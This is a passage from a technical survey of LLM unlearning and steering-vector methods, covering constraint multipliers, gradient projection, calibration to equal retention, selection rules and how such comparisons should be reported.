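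The method also computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights. For the forgetting gradient, it uses nearby weights at which the forgotten facts are easiest to recover, so that small later changes to the weights are less likely to bring them back.

*SAUL* offers better evidence for using a multiplier than the PDU or BLADE comparisons, because it tests several methods with and without one. The scores below combine accuracy on TOFU's retained authors, real authors and world facts. All methods were tuned so that their outputs had similarly little overlap with the forgotten answers.

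| Method | Without multiplier | With multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate optimisers for forgetting and retention | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Relearning-resilient unlearning | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| SAUL without shifted weights for forgetting | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| SAUL | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The gain is 2 to 5 points for most methods and 15 for SAUL. Some of it may come from extra tuning, because the versions with a multiplier also have a tuned threshold and multiplier step size, while the published settings for the other versions list no tuned weight in their place. The quadratic penalty again has little effect. On MUSE Books, it can add at most 0.017 to a weight that starts at 1.

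On the same test, PDU scored 66.2 and left more of the answers it was meant to forget intact, with an overlap of 0.17 against SAUL's 0.02. On WMDP, where the methods had similar levels of forgetting, SAUL's advantage nearly disappeared, with an MMLU accuracy of 54.2% against BLUR's 54.0%.

A limit on forgetting prevents excessive forgetting only if the threshold is sensible. *SAUL* uses α = 10 on TOFU. If α is the usual average loss per token, forgotten tokens must have a typical probability of about one in 22,000. *BLADE* reports that a retrained 1B model gives forgotten answers a length-adjusted probability of 0.166, which is a cross-entropy of only about 1.8 nats. On MUSE Books, SAUL scored 0.77 on knowledge of the forgotten books, although its tuning had aimed for about 5 and a retrained model scored 28.9. A trainer could set α from a retrained model's loss, if one is available, or from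 the loss on similar facts that the model never learned.

### An equality constraint and its penalty coefficient

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li et al., 2026) divides the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set and all the rest. In one experiment, an image classifier has to forget aquarium fish while still recognising other kinds of fish. The first training stage uses an augmented Lagrangian to increase the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the less related images exactly at its original value. Unlike a budget, this equality constraint penalises a fall in that loss as well as a rise.

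In tests on a small image classifier, penalty coefficients of 5, 10 and 20 gave nearly the same results. Test accuracy was 2.3–3.0% on aquarium fish, 77.8–78.2% on other fish, and 81.0–81.1% on everything else. These results may not apply to language models. They were also measured after a second training stage six times as long as the first, which could have removed differences caused by the coefficient.

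After the first stage alone, the classifier can recognise almost none of the other fish. The second stage restores that ability by changing the gradient.

### Changing the gradient instead of the weight

When two gradients conflict, a trainer can remove the part of one that works against the other. Suppose the forget gradient is (1, 0) and the retain gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). With a retain weight of 2, their weighted sum is (−0.2, 1.6), and a step against it raises the forget loss. Removing the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient leaves (0, 0.8). A small step now reduces the forget loss as fast as the forget gradient alone would, whatever weight the trainer gives this remainder. The retain loss also falls if the weight is above 0.94.

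BLUR is based on this idea. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that with fixed weights from 0.5 to 2, the combined step kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention. They argue that forgetting should take priority when the law requires removal, and state the problem on two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta').$$

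BLUR's lower level finds all models with the lowest possible forget loss, and its upper level selects the one that retains the most. In practice, BLUR combines a forget step with a retain step orthogonal to the forget gradient.

This formulation depends heavily on the forget loss. The gradient ascent loss has no minimum, so the lower-level problem has no solution. Even with a bounded loss, giving forgetting strict priority allows any amount of damage in exchange for a slight improvement in forgetting. A developer with a firm limit on damage needs a retention budget instead.

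Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate the advantage over a weighted sum with the toy problem of minimising (θ − 2)² among the values of θ that minimise |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|. Those values run from −1 to 1, so the answer is θ = 1. A weighted sum gives the same answer if the weight on the second function is finite and at least 1, but not if it is lower. The example therefore supports their claim that a weighted sum isn't equivalent for an arbitrary weight, but it shows only that the weight must be high enough. The advantage is clearer for smooth losses, where minimising a weighted sum with a finite weight usually leaves the second function above its minimum.

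The original BLUR paper reports that BLUR improved forgetting by 19% and utility by 11.7% over the best earlier methods on MUSE News. Later comparisons are less favourable. In *BLADE*, BLUR with the NPO loss scored 0.478 on MUSE News, below plain NPO's 0.522, and its utility was only 0.089 after forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors on the 1B model, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between seeds. In *SAUL*, BLUR scored 71.4 on TOFU but still gave 36% of the forgotten answers, as measured by an automated judge. *SAUL* used the original paper's settings for this test, but other researchers tuned BLUR for the tests in *BLADE*, and their settings may not have suited it.

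Cheng and colleagues use projection to restore recognition of the other fish. They take the gradient of the loss on images of those fish and remove the parts that would change the average loss on aquarium fish or on the less related images. With plain projection, the average loss on aquarium fish stayed nearly constant, but accuracy on the aquarium fish training images rose from zero to 18.9%. Some of the forgotten images had become easy to classify again, while the loss on others had risen, offsetting the drop.

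To prevent this, they also penalise changes in the distribution of losses, using the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two equally long lists of losses, the squared distance is the average squared difference between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted. If two forgotten images each have a loss of 5, and later have losses of 0.1 and 9.9, the average loss is unchanged but the squared distance is about 24. With this penalty, training accuracy on aquarium fish stayed at zero, but test accuracy on other fish was 78.2% instead of 87.0%.

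If the retain loss is already over budget, projection won't bring it back down, because projection just keeps the loss from changing. It does so only to first order, so small errors accumulate. The gradients also need to be accurate, because a projection based on one small batch mainly protects that batch. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues averaged the gradient on less related examples over ten batches in several experiments. They also used plain gradient descent. Adam would rescale each coordinate, so the step would no longer be orthogonal to the gradients they wanted to protect.

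### How many settings replace one weight

All of these methods replace λ with other settings. The table leaves out settings that almost any training run needs, such as one learning rate and the number of steps.

| Method | Settings in place of λ | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dual update | Budget, dual step size, starting λ | 3 |
| PDU | The same three, plus warm-up length | 4 |
| BLADE | Budget multiplier, ρ, starting λ, speed of decrease, number of repair steps, their learning rate | 6 |
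| SAUL | Threshold, μ, starting λ, two distances for shifting the weights | 5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Penalty coefficient, weight of the distribution penalty, second learning rate, length of the second stage | 4, plus a division of the retain set |
| BLUR | Relative size of the forget and retain steps | 1 |

The number of settings matters less than how many of them need to change for a new task. BLADE kept five of its six settings the same on every benchmark and changed only the budget multiplier. Cheng and colleagues kept the penalty coefficient at 10 and the weight of the distribution penalty at 0.5 throughout. SAUL's threshold, by contrast, ranged from 0.0015 on WMDP to 55 on MUSE Books because the forget losses had different scales.

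Trying three values for each of BLADE's six settings would take 729 runs, far more than a sweep over λ. To limit the number of runs, a trainer can start with the plain dual update and tune only its step size. If the multiplier still oscillates, she can add a quadratic penalty and increase ρ until the oscillation stops, and try repair steps or projection only if that fails.

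## How far published comparisons depend on the weight

When a paper reports that one method beats another, part of the gap may come from the choice of retain weights. An invented example in the one-number model shows how large that part can be. Vector A has a benefit of *g* = 2 per unit of length and a sensitivity of *F* = 4. Vector B has *g* = 3 and *F* = 16.

| Vector | λ | Gain | KL (nats) | Gain at a KL of 0.1 |
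|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| A | 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A researcher who ran A at λ = 4 and B at λ = 1 would report that B is more than twice as effective. If she changed A's weight to 1, A would be nearly twice as effective as B. In both comparisons the more effective vector also disturbs the model more, so neither comparison shows which vector is better. At a common KL of 0.1 nats, A gains a third more than B, and in this simple model the same holds at any other common KL. Real frontiers can cross, and then the better method depends on how much damage is acceptable.

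### Restoring retention to a common level

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that wrote *FishBack*, apply the same idea to unlearning in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They bring every unlearned model back to roughly the same retention and then compare only how much each has forgotten.

They measure both retention and forgetting by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. A model that needs the first 4 tokens of a 20-token answer has an extraction strength of 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. A good unlearned model scores high on answers it should retain and low on those it should forget.

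The calibration has five steps:

1. Measure the original model's extraction strength on retained examples that play no part in the unlearning.
2. Choose the share τ of that score that every model must keep. Wang and colleagues use 0.95 for Phi-1.5, a small model, and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B.
3. Mix the original weights θ<sub>0</sub> with the unlearned weights θ to get (1 − α)θ<sub>0</sub> + αθ. At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the unlearned one.
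4. Find the largest α at which the mixed model still keeps the required share. Retention falls fairly steadily as α rises, so a binary search works: try 0.5, then 0.75 if that passes or 0.25 if it fails, and so on.
5. Compare the mixed models' extraction strength on the forget set.

The table shows the effect on Llama-2-7B when the model has to forget 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors. GA is gradient ascent without a retain loss, and GA+KL adds a KL penalty. The NPO runs also use a KL penalty.

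| Method | Retained, uncalibrated | Forget set, uncalibrated | Retained, calibrated | Forget set, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.828 | 0.774 | | |
| GA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |
| GA+KL | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |

Without calibration, NPO removes the least knowledge of the four methods. With calibration, NPO ranks second, close behind GA+KL, and GA falls from a tie for first to last. GA achieved perfect forgetting by destroying the model, and restoring most of the knowledge the model was meant to retain also restores most of what it was meant to forget.

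The new order does not hold in every setting. When Llama-2-7B must forget 1% of the authors, GA beats NPO after calibration, both on the original answers (0.133 against 0.254) and on paraphrased ones (0.023 against 0.170). GradDiff comes first at 1% and 10% but third at 5%.

Three of the four calibrated models in the table also miss the retention target, scoring below 0.745 (90% of 0.828). This may be because the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, even if that α failed the test. GA+KL and NPO ended with the same retention, so comparing them is still fair. RMU retained slightly less than either but leaked far more.

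Wang and colleagues argue for using mixed models, even if a developer might object that nobody would deploy them, because mixing changes a model smoothly, takes little compute and works for any method. They say that retuning each method to a common retention takes a lot of compute and often fails to reach it. The ranking by exact answers stayed the same when they tried other values of τ at 5%.

### The weight still matters after calibration

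Mixing the trained weights with the original weights, like rescaling a steering vector, can shrink the change that training made but can't improve its direction. Unlearning usually takes large steps, so the direction still depends on λ.

Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of λ matters by sweeping it for three methods and calibrating every run. The table gives extraction strength (lower is better) on the forget set for Llama-2-7B at 5%.

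| λ | GradDiff | GA+KL | NPO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.690 | 0.606 | GradDiff |
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.699 | 0.606 | GradDiff |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.410 | 0.618 | GradDiff |
| 7 | 0.209 | 0.542 | 0.476 | GradDiff |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.095 | 0.476 | GA+KL |
| 20 | 0.560 | 0.122 | 0.110 | NPO |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.349 | 0.044 | NPO |
| 100 | 0.745 | 0.397 | 0.102 | NPO |

Each of the three methods ranks first at some common weight. Giving all methods the same λ does not ensure a fair comparison, because GradDiff's retain loss is a cross-entropy and the other two use KL. At a weight of 1, which Wang and colleagues describe as the suggested default for NPO, NPO scores 0.606, not far below the original model's 0.774. At a weight of 20, it scores 0.110. Some of PDU's baselines, which all ran at λ = 1, may have underperformed for the same reason.

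For their main results, Wang and colleagues used one weight per method for both models and all forget-set sizes: 2 for GradDiff, 10 for GA+KL and 20 for NPO. With those weights, GA+KL performs best on the 5% forget set and GradDiff performs much worse. If each method used its best weight for this setting, NPO would perform best (0.044), and GradDiff (0.090) and GA+KL (0.095) would be nearly equal.

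The evidence better supports the paper's broader conclusion that NPO falls short of its reputation and that earlier methods do well with a tuned weight. Even with the best weight for each setting, NPO does worse than GA+KL at 1% (0.138 against 0.012) and worse than GradDiff at 10% (0.321 against 0.098).

Some of the variation in the table is probably noise. The GA+KL score falls from 0.542 to 0.095 between λ = 7 and λ = 10, and a metric that requires word-for-word completion can jump when a few tokens change. Retention also varies between 0.72 and 0.78 across these runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

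Other training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Stopping GA+KL early improved its score at 5% from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised its retention from 0.721 to 0.793. That gain is several times the gap between GA+KL and NPO in the main results. A researcher who tuned the number of epochs only for her own method, and not for the baseline, could report such a gain as an advantage of the method.

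### How the selection rule changes the ranking

Most papers run several configurations of a method and report one. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built a common code base for unlearning and compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. They warn that the rule for selecting a configuration can significantly change the methods' ranking.

They scored the selected models on three criteria. Forgetting combines four measures of remaining knowledge, one of which is extraction strength. Privacy combines four membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. A model scores well on privacy if it resembles one retrained without the forget set. Utility combines TOFU's utility measure with fluency on the forget set. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The last column of the table gives the overall score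 recalculated without privacy. The two Idk methods teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
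| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When the score leaves out privacy, GradDiff goes from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The retrained model, the ideal result of unlearning, would rank below six of the eight methods because excessive forgetting raises this score, as it did in BLADE's comparison.

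The same problem affects the selection of configurations. Privacy attacks need a retrained reference model, which developers normally don't have, so Dorna and colleagues selected each method's configuration on forgetting and utility alone. This favours configurations that forget too much, which the final ranking then penalises. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 may therefore be partly due to the configuration selected. A gentler one, perhaps with a higher retain weight, might have scored better overall.

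The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of λ from the effects of the other settings. SimNPO's lead over RMU is only about 0.01, which is too small to show which method is better. The large drop from forgetting too much is more informative because it distinguishes methods with similar utility scores.

Giving each method the same number of trials is much fairer than tuning only the new one, but it doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. With 27 trials, a researcher can try 27 values of one constant, or only three values of each of three constants in every combination. Wang and colleagues tuned less evenly, trying eight weights for GradDiff, ten values of β and then eight weights for NPO, and nothing for GA, which has no weight to tune.

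Shkabrii and colleagues cite work by Dorna and colleagues as a reason to compare whole frontiers instead of one checkpoint per method. PDU's scores differ across papers, which suggests that results can also depend on who does the tuning.

### Steering vectors at equal KL

Many steering vectors are made without a retain loss. An engineer computes the direction from examples and then picks a strength, which determines the position on the frontier as λ does for a trained vector. To show that a direction is special, researchers often compare it with random vectors of the same length. That comparison is unreliable because the model's predictions can be much more sensitive to one direction than another.

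In the earlier two-coordinate example, the KL is ½(16*u*₁² + *u*₂²), so a vector of length 0.2 causes 0.32 nats of drift along the first coordinate and 0.02 along the second. Causing 0.1 nats takes a length of 0.11 along the first and 0.45 along the second. In the extreme case, where a direction has no first-order effect on the logits, the two largest terms in the bound from Azizi and colleagues vanish, and the bound allows a strength of $(16\varepsilon)^{1/4}/\sqrt{L}$. With their budget of 0.001 nats and *L* = 0.1, that is 1.12, about four times the strength their formula gave for *a* = 0.2.

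Two models with equal KL from the original can still drift from it in different ways. Entesari and colleagues show that the KL between the outputs under two steering vectors *u* and *v* is approximately ½(*u* − *v*)<sup>⊤</sup>*F*(*u* − *v*). The two vectors above, each 0.1 nats from the original model, are therefore about 0.2 nats from each other.

Luo and colleagues' audit, STEERCHECK, compares steering vectors at equal KL. The vector they tested is meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They computed it at layer 28 as the average difference in activations between paired examples of good and bad behaviour. They then searched for a strength for this vector and each control that put the KL on neutral prompts between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, averaged over 16 tokens. They didn't use the behaviour scores in this search, so no vector could gain an advantage from having its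 strength tuned for the target behaviour.

They compared the vector with 960 control interventions, 320 of each kind:

- **Isotropic controls** point in random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these are nearly always close to perpendicular to the tested vector.
- **Subspace controls** are random directions within the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most.
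- **Sign-randomised controls** use the same paired examples, but with good and bad swapped at random within each pair before averaging.

The tested vector produced an average shift of 4.23 towards the better answer. The table shows the controls' results at the same KL. The *p*-values are adjusted for the three comparisons, and Luo and colleagues required a value below 0.01.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the vector | *p* | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
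|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The vector beat the isotropic and subspace controls but not the sign-randomised ones. It failed narrowly, as four sign-randomised controls beat it and it would have passed if only two had. This is partly because many sign-randomised vectors still point in much the same direction as the original. The four that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so their results are only weak evidence against the vector, although they do undermine any claim that this exact direction is unique.

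On average, the isotropic controls moved the preference by 1.12 in the intended direction, 26.5% of the vector's effect. Anyone who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one would attribute that quarter to the vector's meaning. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the effect. Reversing the vector shifted the preference by 3.90 the other way, so direction still matters a great deal.

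The vector also failed a stricter test on the prompts where it worked worst, against all three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass that test, so this failure is weaker evidence. Vectors for switching from English to French did pass it on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Because the KL is matched only approximately, some differences in effect may come from differences in KL. For small steps, the effect grows with the square root of the KL, so a vector at 0.11 nats could have an effect 11% larger than the same vector at 0.09. The tested vector's effect is only 3% above the 95th percentile of the sign-randomised controls, so matching the KL more closely could change which controls have a larger effect. Luo and colleagues also found that the effect per square root of KL varied with the budget, so their results at 0.1 nats may not hold at 0.01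 or 1.

Equal KL on neutral prompts also doesn't ensure equal damage elsewhere. Luo and colleagues ran a further test on 64 facts, using two models and two ways of scoring answers. Steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered that score by more than the permitted margin when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector may have made the model contradict users in general, an effect that did not show up on the neutral prompts.

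The main comparison covers one behaviour, one layer and one model. It is good evidence that a control needs the same KL as the vector, but the 26.5% figure may be very different for other vectors.

### Papers that report little sensitivity

Some researchers find that the weight hardly matters. The strength of their evidence depends on how widely they varied the weight, whether they tuned the baselines as carefully as their own method, and how many models they tested.

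Sasaki and colleagues make the strongest case that their method doesn't rely on one narrowly tuned weight, using four models and two kinds of retained knowledge. Their sweeps largely support this conclusion, apart from the failure on one model at the highest retain weight.

Their robustness claim covers only their own method, but a ranking also depends on how sensitive the baselines are to the weight. If the new method works at any weight and a baseline works only at a few, a poorly chosen common weight will exaggerate the new method's advantage. In their main results, two baselines use the same λ as the new method on every model (0.6 on three models and 0.95 on the fourth). One of these baselines uses gradient ascent on harmful examples, and its loss has a very different scale from the new method's.

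Even so, the choice of λ is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. On OLMo-2-7B, jailbreak prompts succeed 42.1% of the time against the gradient-ascent baseline and 0.3% against the new method, which also retains more medical accuracy (47.5% against 46.3%). To match the new method, a different weight would have to cut the baseline's jailbreak rate by a factor of more than 100 without reducing its accuracy further. The gap on Llama-3.2-3B is much less secure. The Eraser baseline has a jailbreak rate of 0.7% and an accuracy of 45.0%, while the new method has 0.1% and 44.7%. These differences are small enough that another λ for either method could change the order.

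The evidence from other papers is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found that changing a penalty coefficient had almost no effect, but they varied it only by a factor of four, on a small image classifier. BLADE's scores also changed little, but each was a harmonic mean of forgetting and retention, which can stay nearly the same when one rises and the other falls.

This evidence gives little reason to trust a narrow win at a single weight. A large lead is more credible if the winning method also retains at least as much, or if it wins at every acceptable level of retention, as GRAPHSU did under any perplexity cap from 3.27 to 79. Most of the direct evidence comes from TOFU and from models with at most seven billion parameters, so nobody knows how often the weight changes rankings for larger models.

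### What a report should state

Readers can judge a comparison for themselves if it includes the following:

1. **The objective.** Give the full formula, including which loss λ multiplies. State the units, whether the code sums or averages over tokens, and the order of the distributions in any KL divergence. For an activation loss, name the layer.
2. **The grid.** List every value of λ, along with the learning rates, training lengths and steering strengths. Include the runs that failed.
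3. **The selection rule.** State the rule that picked the reported configuration and the data it used. If the final score includes a criterion that the rule left out, as privacy was in OpenUnlearning, say so.
4. **The tuning effort for each method.** Give the number of runs and the constants that they varied. If a baseline kept its published settings, say whether those settings came from the same model and benchmark.
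5. **The whole frontier.** Plot all runs, with the original model and, if possible, a retrained one. A reader with a different limit on damage can then choose another point.
6. **Retention on held-out data.** Report it separately for data closely related to the target. Cheng and colleagues point out that an average over the whole retain set can hide damage there.
7. **A comparison at equal retention.** State the common level, the tolerance and the retention that each method actually reached. Repeat the comparison at a second level in case the frontiers cross.

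An engineer could report most of this in one paragraph. For two invented vectors, A and B, she could write that she minimised the target loss plus λ times the KL divergence, measured in nats per token with the original model as the first argument. She tried nine weights from 0.01 to 100, three learning rates and three seeds, for a total of 81 runs per vector. On validation prompts, she selected the setting with the highest gain among those with a KL of at most 0.1 nats. On test prompts, A gained 0.45 at a KL of 0.098 nats, and B gained 0.34 at 0.097.
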